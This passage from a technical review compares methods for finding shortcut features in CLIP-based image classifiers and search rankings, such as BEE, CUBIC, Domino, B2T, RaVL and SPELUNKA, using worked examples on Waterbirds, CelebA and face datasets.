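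For a probe trained on Waterbirds, the influence on "waterbird" was 0.31 for "ocean", 0.07 for "natural lake", −0.15 for "broadleaf forest" and −0.19 for "bamboo forest". The texts also predicted the probe's accuracy on real images surprisingly well:

| Group | Predicted from text | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
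| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that text can influence an image classifier when they continued to train the probe on texts about the two rare groups. Its accuracy on real images of waterbirds on land rose to 55.6%. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) also trains a classifier on image embeddings first and then on text.

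The predictions were much worse on a dataset of coloured shapes. The training images contained only orange triangles and green squares. For pink triangles, the accuracy predicted from the texts was 50.4%, but the probe classified 98.6% of the real images correctly. This looks like a false alarm, although Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles among the failures that DrML correctly identified, because the training images included none.

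DrML's main limitation is that an auditor has to supply the list of attributes. For Waterbirds, the list included the four kinds of scene used to make the dataset, so the experiment doesn't test whether an auditor would have thought of them. A long list of guesses doesn't solve this, because the number of subsets doubles with each added attribute. With 294 attributes, an exact calculation would need $2^{293}$ comparisons for each.

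### BEE: candidates from the training images

BEE, short for "Bridging Explainability and Embeddings", gets its candidates from the training images and scores each one separately. Păduraru and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026, after two earlier versions called *ConceptDrift* and *WASP*. It has six steps:

1. Set each class's weight vector $w_k$ to the text embedding of the class name. At this point the probe is a zero-shot classifier.
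2. Train the weights on labelled image embeddings and rescale each $w_k$ to length 1 after every update.
3. Have a captioning model describe the training images, and extract key phrases from the captions.
4. Remove references to the classes. A language model shortens "bird sitting on a boat" to "boat", and WordNet, a database of word relations, helps to catch species names such as "pelican".
5. Embed each remaining phrase as a vector $c$ and give it the score
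$$s_k(c)=w_k\cdot c-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot c .$$
6. Rank the phrases for each class and cut the ranking where the curve of scores bends.

In its last step, BEE smooths the ranked scores, draws a straight line from the first to the last, and finds where the curve is furthest below the line. For example, if the scores were 0.40, 0.35, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, without smoothing, the line would pass through 0.40, 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The largest gap, 0.12, would be at the third phrase, so BEE would keep the first three.

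This rule adapts to each class, but it keeps at least one phrase whenever any score is positive. Even a probe without shortcuts would therefore usually get a list, so the auditor can't treat the existence of a list as evidence of shortcuts.

On Waterbirds, 294 candidates remained after filtering. These are some of the scores that Păduraru and colleagues report:

| Landbird | Score | Waterbird | Score |
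|---|---|---|---|
| forest floor | 0.056 | swimming in the water | 0.115 |
| bamboo forest floor | 0.051 | water lily | 0.109 |
| forest | 0.047 | water | 0.106 |
| ground | 0.043 | flying over the ocean | 0.065 |
| log | 0.043 | lifeguard | 0.061 |
| platform | 0.036 | pond | 0.053 |

The first twelve phrases for waterbirds all contain the word "water", so a long list can describe a single shortcut. Even these small scores can have a large effect, because BEE divides the class scores by CLIP's temperature of 1/100. If a lake behind the bird adds 0.2 times the "water" vector to the image embedding (an amount invented for illustration), the score difference between the classes grows by $100\times0.2\times0.106\approx2.1$, which multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by about eight.

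For a linear probe, this calculation is exact if we know how the embedding changes. But we don't know whether a real lake in an image shifts the image's embedding in the direction of the text embedding of "water".

BEE doesn't need much computing power. For ImageNet, where filtering left 368,170 candidates, preparing the phrases took 12 hours on consumer graphics cards. After that, training a probe took about two minutes per encoder.

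### Weaknesses in the candidates and the score

BEE can only find details that appear in the captions, and Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models leave some out. The choice of language model for the filter seems to matter less. To compare variants of BEE, they added the listed concepts to the prompts of a zero-shot classifier and measured its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 50.3% with Llama 3.1 as the filter and 49.5% with GPT-3.5. It was 46.3% when they kept the top 30 candidates instead of cutting the list at the bend.

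The score has a less obvious problem when there are many classes. The minimum that BEE subtracts from a concept's match is the same for every class, because it depends only on the concept. One very dissimilar class can therefore push a concept up in every other class's ranking. Here is an invented example with three classes:

| Concept | Match with husky | Match with wolf | Match with camel | Score for husky |
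|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| sled | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

"Snow" ranks above "sled" for huskies because camels match "snow" so poorly, although "sled" separates huskies from wolves much better. Subtracting the average match over the classes instead of the minimum would reverse the order, with scores of 0.12 for "snow" and 0.14 for "sled". With 1,000 classes, an extremely low minimum is even more likely.

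A phrase can also score highly because it describes something that looks like the class. BEE's top phrases for the ImageNet class "crossword" include "reading a newspaper", which is a plausible shortcut, and "crochet squares". Few photographs of crosswords are likely to contain crochet, so the probe is probably responding to the grid of squares that both share. The classifier may well mistake a crochet blanket for a crossword, but an auditor who searched the training data for a correlation with crochet would probably find none.

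Some words that match a probe's weights reflect how people write captions. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) describes earlier work that compared text embeddings with the weights of a probe for detecting machine-made images. "Blurry" matched particular image generators, and one can check their pictures for blur. "Deeplearning" and "generative" matched images from an older type of generator, probably because such words accompanied these images in CLIP's training data. These two words don't identify the visual feature the probe detects.

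### CUBIC: the difference between two descriptions

CUBIC, the detector of Méndez and colleagues, embeds a concept by comparing two descriptions. For a probe that separates waterbirds from landbirds, let $n=w_{\text{waterbird}}-w_{\text{landbird}}$. This vector is the *normal* of the decision boundary, meaning that it points in the direction in which an embedding moves most directly from "landbird" to "waterbird". With $f$ for the text encoder, the score of a concept $C$ is

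$$\cos\big(n,\;f(\text{bird with }C)-f(\text{bird})\big).$$

A positive score means that adding the concept to the description moves the embedding towards "waterbird".

The subtraction cancels a constant modality gap. If each text embedding is $g$ away from the embedding of a matching image, then

$$(z_{\text{bird with }C}-g)-(z_{\text{bird}}-g)=z_{\text{bird with }C}-z_{\text{bird}} .$$

BEE turns out to use the same vector $n$ when there are only two classes. Its score for "waterbird" becomes

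$$w_1\cdot c-\min(w_1\cdot c,\;w_2\cdot c)=\max\big(0,\;(w_1-w_2)\cdot c\big)=\max(0,\;n\cdot c).$$

The score for "landbird" is likewise $\max(0,-n\cdot c)$, so each concept can count towards only one class. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they embed the concept. BEE uses the phrase alone, so its score includes the term $-n\cdot g$. With two classes, this offset is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't change how phrases rank by $n\cdot c$, but it can move a phrase from one class's list to the other's.

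Let's calculate both scores in an invented space with four coordinates: the bird's body (positive for waterbirds), the setting (positive for water, negative for land), other content that the probe ignores, and the gap between images and text. Suppose training gives $n=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0,\,-0.1)$.

| Concept | Phrase embedding $c$ | $n\cdot c$ (BEE) | Shift from "bird" | Cosine with $n$ (CUBIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
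| water | (0, 0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.21 | (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.48 |
| forest | (0, −0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | −0.37 | (0, −0.3, 0.4, 0) | −0.48 |
| bench | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.08 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0 |

Both methods correctly link water to waterbirds and forest to landbirds. But the gap lowers each of BEE's values by 0.08, which makes "forest" look stronger than "water" and puts the irrelevant "bench" on the landbird list. CUBIC gives water and forest equal strength and "bench" a score of zero.

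CUBIC's cosine ignores the length of the shift, so a concept that barely changes the embedding can score as high as one that changes it a lot. CUBIC also needs a noun that covers both classes. "Bird" is an obvious choice for Waterbirds, but no noun covers fire trucks and peafowl as naturally.

### What a score of zero means

Méndez and colleagues compared CUBIC's score for water with $\Delta$, the measured effect of the background on accuracy, across their Waterbirds probes. The two measures put the probes in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99), so the score is a good way to tell which of several similar probes relies more on water.

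The individual values are harder to interpret. Two probes with almost no measured effect had scores of 0.045 and 0.033. A third had a score of −0.002 but an effect of −11.4 points, meaning that water pushed it towards "landbird". An auditor who treated positive scores as evidence of a shortcut and scores near zero as harmless would wrongly suspect the first two probes and miss a sizeable shortcut in the third.

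One likely cause is that CLIP's text encoder links water with waterbirds. Suppose adding "water" to a description also moves its embedding slightly toward a waterbird's body, so the shift in the example becomes $(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.4,\,0)$. A perfect probe that uses only the body has $n=(1,\,0,\,0,\,0)$. Its cosine with this shift is 0.20, even though it doesn't use water. Subtracting the plain description doesn't remove this error, because the error varies between texts.

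A probe trained on balanced data would provide a better reference point, since an auditor could compare its score with the suspect probe's. However, to balance the data with respect to water, the auditor must already suspect that water is a shortcut. The rank correlation is also limited evidence for CUBIC as a detector, because it compares one concept across many probes, while an auditor usually needs to compare many concepts within a single probe.

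BEE's results on CelebA suggest that it has a similar problem. Its 20 highest-scoring phrases for dark hair range from 0.121 to 0.140. "Man" scores 0.123, but so does "large", and "person" scores slightly more. BEE lists no phrases for blond hair. The cut-off keeps at least one phrase if any have a positive score, so all 280 candidates probably scored higher for dark hair than for blond. I doubt that every phrase in the captions is a sign of dark hair, so I would not take these scores literally.

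A common offset is a more likely explanation. The weights start at the embeddings of "blonde hair" and "non-blonde hair", and if these differ along a direction that all texts share, every phrase's score shifts the same way. "Woman" could then score far lower than most phrases and still fall on the dark-hair side. Subtracting the median score of all candidates would remove the offset. Păduraru and colleagues instead tried moving the text embeddings towards the image embeddings by half of the modality gap, but the resulting concepts were slightly less useful in zero-shot prompts.

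The BEE paper defends the empty list for blond hair on the grounds that feminine features don't push the model towards either class. That would be plausible after ordinary training, since only 24% of the women in CelebA are blond. But BEE's training gives both classes equal total weight. Women make up 94% of the blond class and 52% of the dark-haired class, so with equal weights a woman is about 1.8 times as likely to be blond as dark-haired, and a probe could use feminine features to help predict blond hair.

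*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) did find such a link in a similar probe. It ranked the named units of a sparse autoencoder by their contribution to the "blond" score, and the top names included "girl" and "woman". An ordinary autoencoder worked much less well for naming the important concepts, which the paper attributes to a lack of units shared between images and text. The probe used a smaller CLIP encoder than BEE's, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

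### Did the encoder or the new data supply the shortcut?

A shortcut in a probe's weights can come from the probe's training data or from the encoder's own training. Better training data for the probe can fix the shortcut in the first case, but a shortcut from the encoder may return in every classifier built on the same encoder.

*SAGE* (2025) defines the encoder's part, which it calls multimodal spurious bias. If most pretraining images that match a text share a feature the text doesn't mention, the model may tie both the image and text embeddings to that feature. The embedding of "a photo of a landbird", for example, may then point partly towards land.

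The best evidence that encoders learn shortcuts in this way comes from a controlled experiment in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). The experiment trained the same network from scratch with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million web images, which differed in how strongly a picture's topic correlated with camera data such as the manufacturer and exposure. The correlations were 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The strongest correlation consistently made the encoder more sensitive to the camera data, and the weakest tended to make it less sensitive. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found a strong relationship between how often concepts occur together in the pretraining data and CLIP's accuracy on them, but didn't vary the data experimentally.

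To separate the two sources in a finished classifier, one can keep the encoder fixed and change how the classifier is trained. Dai and Joshi report these worst-group accuracies for a CLIP vision transformer:

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 35.7% | not reported |
| Ordinary probe | 72.3% | 47.2% |
| Probe with extra weight on rare groups | 85.7% | 89.4% |

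The last two rows use the same embeddings, so the differences of 13 and 42 points come from how the probes learned from their data. On CelebA, most of the ordinary probe's failure is therefore avoidable without changing the encoder. The background may not explain all of the zero-shot classifier's errors, because "waterbird" is an unusual word and CLIP may not associate it with the species it covers.

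Networks trained without CLIP also did worse in the case of the peafowl and the firemen, so a network can learn that shortcut from ImageNet alone, but CLIP could still contribute to it.

BEE's starting point makes the question harder to answer. The text embedding of "waterbird" probably leans towards water before the probe has seen a single training image, and that lean can survive in the final weights. With $w^0$ for the starting weights, the final score difference splits into two parts:

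$$(w_1-w_2)\cdot c=(w_1^0-w_2^0)\cdot c+\big[(w_1-w_1^0)-(w_2-w_2^0)\big]\cdot c .$$

The first part comes from the text encoder, and the second is the change during training. If "water" started at 0.15, training added only 0.06 to reach the final value of 0.21 in the example above. If "forest" went from −0.05 to −0.37, nearly all of its value came from training. *ConceptDrift* describes the method in terms of how the weights move, but BEE's score uses only their final position. Reporting both parts would take almost no extra work.

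The starting point may matter a lot because the weights move slowly. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and BEE uses batches of 1,024, so one pass through the data takes five updates. At BEE's learning rate of 0.0001, each update changes each coordinate by roughly that amount, so one pass can move a weight vector of length 1 by only about 0.014. BEE also stops training early, based on validation accuracy.

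The split doesn't perfectly separate the causes. If the encoder's bias towards water already helps the probe fit its training data, training tends to add little to that bias. The change in weights would then be small, even though a probe that started without the bias would have learned the shortcut from the same data. Training a second probe from zero weights would be a useful check.

### From a linear probe to a fully fine-tuned model

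Many classifiers in use are not linear probes, because their developers also trained the encoder. Păduraru and colleagues say that BEE's shortcuts persist after full fine-tuning. They base this partly on earlier research, which found that spurious and core features tend to remain linearly separable in a network's final layer. A linear probe can therefore represent most shortcuts, but this doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model will rely on the same ones as the probe.

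Their results include a fairly direct comparison. Six encoders from a family called SWAG come in two versions, one with only a linear classifier trained on ImageNet and one with the whole network fine-tuned on it. Păduraru and colleagues tested both versions on generated pictures with suspected shortcuts:

| Encoder | Peafowl with firemen, linear | Peafowl with firemen, fine-tuned | Dog with shrimp and pasta, linear | Dog with shrimp and pasta, fine-tuned |
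|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet 16GF | 78.3% | 99.6% | 90.7% | 78.2% |
| RegNet 32GF | 97.2% | 99.6% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| RegNet 128GF | 90.8% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 88.9% | 84.6% | 59.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.4% | 92.1% | 72.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the peafowl for four of the six encoders, and almost eliminated the errors in the three RegNets. It lowered accuracy on the Bernese mountain dog for five of the six. The food can't be the reason for RegNet 128GF, since the fine-tuned model recognised only 54.4% of the dogs when no food was present. If a linear probe has a shortcut, it is reasonable to suspect that a fine-tuned model has it too, but its strength can change a lot in either direction.

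The number of counterexamples in the training data also seems to affect whether fine-tuning the encoder removes a shortcut. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on Waterbirds and on a version with no counterexamples, where every training bird has the matching background. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.6% for the zero-shot classifier to 70.2%. On the version without counterexamples, it barely changed, from 47.9% to 48.8%.

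Reading a fine-tuned model's own weights is harder, because its embeddings may no longer match CLIP's text embeddings. *Text2Concept* (2023) addresses this by learning a linear map between another model's features and those of CLIP's image encoder. An auditor could use the map to translate the direction for "water" into the other model's feature space and compare it with that model's final-layer weights. The result would depend on the map's accuracy, especially for features that CLIP represents poorly.

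### Comparing classifiers without words

All these methods require a name for the cue, so they are poorly suited to shortcuts such as which camera took the image. Păduraru and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may lose low-level details entirely, but Ramos and colleagues found that they retain traces of the camera and of image compression.

In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2026) use labels that come with medical images instead of words. A classifier for such images might use the scanner model as a shortcut. To test this, they train additional classifiers on the same embeddings to predict metadata such as the scanner model, then compare their weights with those of the medical classifier. If the weights align, the medical classifier probably uses the metadata. If they don't, the embedding may contain information about the scanner model without the classifier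 relying on it. The method detected shortcuts that they had deliberately introduced.

However, a classifier trained to recognise scanners can also learn a shortcut. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept. For example, if one hospital has a newer scanner and sicker patients, the scanner classifier may learn to recognise the disease. Its weights would then align with those of a medical classifier, even one that doesn't use information about the scanner. Training the scanner classifier only on patients with the same diagnosis would reduce this problem, because the disease could no longer help predict the scanner.

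## Finding shortcuts from errors and from search rankings

Reading weights works best for linear probes. Other methods use only a model's outputs on a set of images, so they also work for fine-tuned networks and for models available only through a paid service. The older of these methods, published between 2022 and 2024, start from the model's mistakes. If most of the waterbirds that a classifier gets wrong are standing in forests, the classifier probably relies on water to recognise the others.

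### Describing a classifier's mistakes

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group images by appearance and by type of error at the same time. Each image $i$ has an embedding $z_i$, a label $y_i$ and a prediction $\hat y_i$. Domino assumes that every cluster $j$ has its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions, and looks for the clusters that maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

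At $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger $\gamma$ favours clusters whose images share one kind of outcome, such as waterbirds that the classifier calls landbirds. To name a cluster, Domino subtracts the class's average embedding from the cluster's and returns the phrase whose text embedding has the highest dot product with the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known problem group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph cases with a spurious correlation, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases 41.0% of the time.

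However, a much simpler method, which treats each combination of label and prediction as a cluster, was better at finding the groups that spurious correlations cause. This makes sense because when one shortcut causes most of the mistakes, most of the misclassified images are counterexamples to it. The more complex method helps more when a class has several unrelated problems.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) look for a single direction instead of clusters. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images the original model got right from those it got wrong. To describe the direction, they subtract the embedding of a plain caption from that of a caption with an extra detail, and measure how well the difference aligns with the direction. CUBIC uses the same subtraction, but compares the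 result with the weights of the audited probe.

They tested the method on a classifier of old and young faces. Its training data, taken from CelebA, had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images also rose with the strength of the planted correlation, so it can serve as a rough measure of how consistent the errors are.

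Consistent errors don't always come from a shortcut. For the class "old", the top caption for the errors was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". "Woman" reflects the shortcut, but "young" probably appears because some old people look young and would be hard to classify even without a shortcut. The method also returns only one direction per class, so it can mix two problems or miss the smaller one.

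### Keywords from captions

Both methods need a list of candidate phrases. B2T, short for "Bias-to-Text", gets its candidates from the mistakes themselves. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use three steps for each class:

1. A captioning model describes the misclassified images.
2. A keyword extractor picks up to 20 words or short phrases that are common in these captions.
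3. CLIP compares each keyword $a$ with the misclassified and the correctly classified images of the class.

With $t_a$ for the text embedding of the keyword, and all embeddings scaled to length 1, the score is the difference between two average cosines:

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\in\text{wrong}}z_i\cdot t_a-\frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}}\sum_{i\in\text{right}}z_i\cdot t_a .$$

Here is an invented example with six waterbirds:

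| Keyword | Cosines, wrong images | Average | Cosines, right images | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.25, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| bird | 0.26, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.26 | 0 |

"Bird" matches the misclassified images better than "forest" does, but it matches the correctly classified images equally well, so it doesn't explain the errors. Subtracting a word's similarity to the correctly classified images from its similarity to the misclassified ones rules out such words, and also removes most of the bias between words that the modality gap causes.

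For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues report scores of 2.12 for "forest", 1.94 for "woods" and −0.36 for "bird" in the waterbird class. Each score is a difference between two cosines, which can't exceed 2, so they must have rescaled the scores, presumably by 100. A high-scoring keyword describes what the misclassified images contain, which is usually the opposite of the shortcut. "Forest" scores highly for waterbirds because the classifier relies on water and so misclassifies waterbirds shown in forests.

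B2T and Domino are more alike than they look. The score above equals $t_a\cdot(\bar z_{\text{wrong}}-\bar z_{\text{right}})$, where the bars denote averages. Suppose a Domino cluster contains exactly the misclassified images of a class, and $e$ is the error rate of the class. The class average is then $e\,\bar z_{\text{wrong}}+(1-e)\,\bar z_{\text{right}}$, so Domino's difference is

$$\bar z_{\text{wrong}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}=(1-e)(\bar z_{\text{wrong}}-\bar z_{\text{right}}).$$

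The two methods would rank the same words in the same order. B2T's main advantage is therefore in where it gets its candidates.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the accuracy of its subgroup as evidence that the score measures bias. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both numbers depend on the same images' similarities to the keyword. The score compares these similarities, and subgroup accuracy was measured by how well they separate right from wrong predictions. The two would be strongly correlated even if the keyword had nothing to do with the cause of the errors.

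B2T also found less obvious candidates. CLIP's zero-shot classifier recognised 30.0% of the ants in ImageNet's training set, but only 20.9% of those associated with "flower", which it often misclassified as bees. "Bee" was also a keyword for ants, with almost the same score as "flower". This may be because some of the pictures show bees and are mislabelled, or because the captioning model made the same mistake as CLIP.

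The captions limit what B2T can find. In a test on household objects from around the world, "cave" was the top keyword for misclassified wardrobes. The captioning model had described a wardrobe in a dark room in Tanzania as a cave, so the real cue may be poor lighting. On chest X-rays, the captioning model produced captions such as "broken nose", which are useless for an audit. Kim and colleagues conclude that specialised images need a specialised captioning model.

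### Errors linked to part of an image

A keyword such as "flower" applies to a whole picture, so it doesn't show whether the flower itself misled the classifier. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) investigates this by dividing each image into regions. It computes an embedding for each region and clusters similar ones, so one cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies. For each misclassified image that contains a flower, it finds the region that most resembles the wrong class. If this region is rarely a flower, RaVL discards the flower cluster.

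It ranks the remaining clusters by how much accuracy differs between images with and without the feature:

$$G=\sum_y w_y\,\lvert p^{\text{in}}_y-p^{\text{out}}_y\rvert,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n^{\text{in}}_y,\,n^{\text{out}}_y)}{n^{\text{in}}_y+n^{\text{out}}_y}.$$

Here $p^{\text{in}}_y$ is the accuracy on the $n^{\text{in}}_y$ images of class $y$ that contain the feature, and $p^{\text{out}}_y$ is the accuracy on the $n^{\text{out}}_y$ images that don't. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of butterflies with flowers and 50% of those without. With 100 images of each kind, $w_y=1$ and the class adds 0.40 to $G$. With 190 images with flowers and 10 without, $w_y=0.1$ and the class adds 0.04, although the classifier is the same. The weight limits the influence of gaps measured on few images, but it also makes a shortcut look less important when counterexamples are rare.

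Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 fine-tuned models that had learned a planted correlation. On average, 61.8% of its top ten regions contained the planted feature, compared with 21.2% for a random ordering. Domino scored 17.1% and the method of Jain and colleagues 20.1%, no better than chance. However, neither was designed for regions, so these results are weak evidence of how well they work on whole images. The test was easier than an ordinary audit because all the methods received the correct outlines of the objects and the evaluation data contained many counterexamples.

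RaVL tested existing models and found that a CLIP model recognised fast-food restaurants 48.2 points better when a shop sign was visible. A medical version of CLIP recognised enlarged hearts 15.3 points better in X-rays that showed metal clips from the patient's clothing. The clips are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but a sign with the name of a burger chain is reasonable evidence of a fast-food restaurant.

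A nonzero $G$ doesn't show that a model has learned spurious correlations, though Varma and colleagues take it as evidence that all 12 existing models they examined had done so. $G$ adds up absolute differences in accuracy, so chance differences can't cancel out, and it would almost always be above zero for a harmless feature too.

### Why these methods need counterexamples

All four methods can find a shortcut only if it causes errors in the images they examine. Méndez and colleagues point out that such errors may be missing from validation data that come from the same source as the training data. If every waterbird in a collection is on water, a validation set drawn at random from that collection won't include one on land.

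In the extreme case, a classifier relies only on water. If both kinds of counterexample are removed from the Waterbirds validation set, leaving 467 landbirds on land and 133 waterbirds on water, it classifies all 600 images correctly. B2T then has no misclassified images to caption, and the first average in its score would require dividing by zero. Jain and colleagues' linear classifier has no wrong predictions to separate from the right ones. Domino still finds clusters, but none contains an error. RaVL has no misclassified images from which to calculate a feature's influence.

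Removing only the waterbirds on land would hide the shortcut in the waterbird class, but the landbirds on water would still reveal it. For landbirds, B2T's top keywords on the full validation set are "ocean", "beach" and "surfer". An auditor should check the errors of every class, because one class may have counterexamples even if another has none.

Real classifiers also make mistakes for other reasons, so these methods may return a list even without counterexamples. The list just won't contain the shortcut. To see how B2T's score changes, suppose that a classifier recognises 60% of waterbirds on land and 96% of those on water. Suppose also that an image's cosine with "forest" is on average 0.04 higher on land. The score for "forest" is then 0.04 times the difference between the share of land backgrounds among the wrong images and the share among the right ones. Multiplied by 100, it comes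 to:

| Waterbirds in the validation set | Wrong: on land, on water | Right: on land, on water | Share on land: wrong, right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 133 on land and 133 on water | 53, 5 | 80, 128 | 91%, 38% | 2.1 |
| Same mix as the training data, 13 and 264 | 5, 11 | 8, 253 | 31%, 3% | 1.1 |
| No counterexamples, 0 and 277 | 0, 11 | 0, 266 | 0%, 0% | 0 |

The accuracies and the 0.04 are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The classifier is the same in all three rows, but the evidence of its shortcut gradually disappears. The middle row is also less reliable than its score of 1.1 suggests, because only five misclassified waterbirds are on land, so "forest" might not appear in enough captions to become a keyword. In the last row, B2T could still report whatever the 11 remaining mistakes have in common, such as distant or blurry birds.

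Jain and colleagues tested a situation like the middle row by giving their validation set the same correlation as the training set. Their method still identified gender as the problem. But 20% of those faces were counterexamples, compared with about 5% of the waterbirds here, so the result doesn't show that the method works with only a few counterexamples.

BEE and CUBIC avoid this requirement by reading the classifier's weights. Another approach is to look at the images a model ranks highest, which can reveal a preference even when the model makes no mistakes.

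### SPELUNKA: comparing the top results with the whole collection

CLIP-style models often serve as search engines. The user types a query, and the model ranks the images by their similarity to it. There are no class labels, so the notion of a misclassified image doesn't apply. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for hidden preferences in such rankings. The method has five steps:

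1. A captioning model describes every image in the collection.
2. A language model extracts short phrases from the captions, such as "smiling" or "brick wall". Parent and colleagues call these *entities*.
3. A clustering algorithm merges phrases with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television".
4. The audited model ranks the images for a query.
5. For each entity, SPELUNKA subtracts its share of all images from its share of the top $k$ images.

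For example, if 30% of all the people in a collection are smiling but 45% of those in the top results for "person" are, the shift is 15 percentage points. To test whether a shift could be due to chance, SPELUNKA draws 1,000 random samples of the images with replacement (the *bootstrap*). It reports the entity if the resulting 95% confidence interval excludes zero. In most of the experiments, the shift also has to be at least 5 points. This minimum is useful because, with many entities tested, some would pass the first test by chance.

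If an auditor searches a mixed collection of birds for "waterbird", pictures of water should be more common in the top results even for a perfect model, so this skew alone doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut. Parent and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using queries that fit every image, such as "person" for a collection of people. Since all the images are correct answers, there is no obvious reason for a model to rank smiling people higher. It might still rank clear pictures in which the person fills the frame higher, and smiling could be more common in those.

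### When an imperfect captioner is good enough

Captioning models miss things and invent others. Parent and colleagues prove that such errors don't reverse the direction of a shift, under one important assumption. Let $\alpha$ be the true-positive rate, the probability that the captioner mentions an entity that is in the image, and $\beta$ the false-positive rate, the probability that it mentions one that isn't. If the true share of images with the entity is $p$, the expected share of captions that mention it is

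$$\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)p .$$

Subtracting this for the whole collection from the same expression for the top results cancels the first $\beta$:

$$\text{observed shift}=(\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true shift}.$$

Suppose the captioner mentions 70% of real smiles ($\alpha = 0.7$) and invents a smile in 5% of the other images ($\beta = 0.05$). If 40% of all the people and 60% of those in the top results are smiling, 31% of all captions and 44% of captions for the top results will mention a smile. The observed shift is then 13 points instead of 20. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the observed shift has the right sign, but it is too small whenever the captioner makes mistakes.

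The proof assumes that the captioner has the same two error rates in the top results as in the whole collection, which may well be false. The top results for "person" are probably clear, typical pictures, in which a smile is easier to notice. If 40% of people are smiling in both sets, but the captioner mentions 90% of the smiles in the top results and only 60% overall, the captions will show smiles at rates of 39% and 27%, a 12-point shift even though the true rates are equal.

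An auditor can test the assumption by checking by hand for smiles in, say, 100 of the top images and 100 random ones, which gives an estimate of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each set. Using another captioner is less convincing. Parent and colleagues found similar results with three captioning models, but all three might detect smiles more reliably in clear pictures. The bootstrap doesn't test the assumption, because it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of images.

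Even if the assumption holds, chance can reverse the sign in a small sample. With $n$ images in the collection, Parent and colleagues prove that the observed shift is within

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\Big)\log\tfrac4\delta}$$

of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is about 15 points. This is a cautious bound, and the bootstrap intervals are usually narrower. But it means that the proof alone says nothing about the many reported shifts of 5–10 points.

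### SPELUNKA's results

The most convincing test used a preference with a known cause. Parent and colleagues turned a random half of a set of television photographs black and white, then had CLIP rank the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 was black and white, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the entity with the largest shift. Because Parent and colleagues chose the pictures at random, differences between the televisions can't explain the result. When they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, the shares of black-and-white and color photographs became roughly equal again.

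They also checked whether shifts on FairFace recurred on UTKFace, another dataset of faces. For the query "person", 14 of 15 shifts had the same sign on both. For instance, with AIMv2, an image–text model from Apple, "Asian woman" was overrepresented by 18.7 points on FairFace and 16.8 on UTKFace. The exception was "smiling" with one of the CLIP models, where the shift was −8.7 points on FairFace and +2.0 on UTKFace.

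Such agreement would be very unlikely if the shifts were random. However, each of the 15 cases pairs an entity with a model, and several are closely related, so they are not 15 independent confirmations. Some shifts almost disappeared on the second dataset. For example, the shift for "shirt" with another CLIP model fell from 6.1 to 0.4 points. If the captioner is more accurate on the top results, the resulting error could also recur on both datasets.

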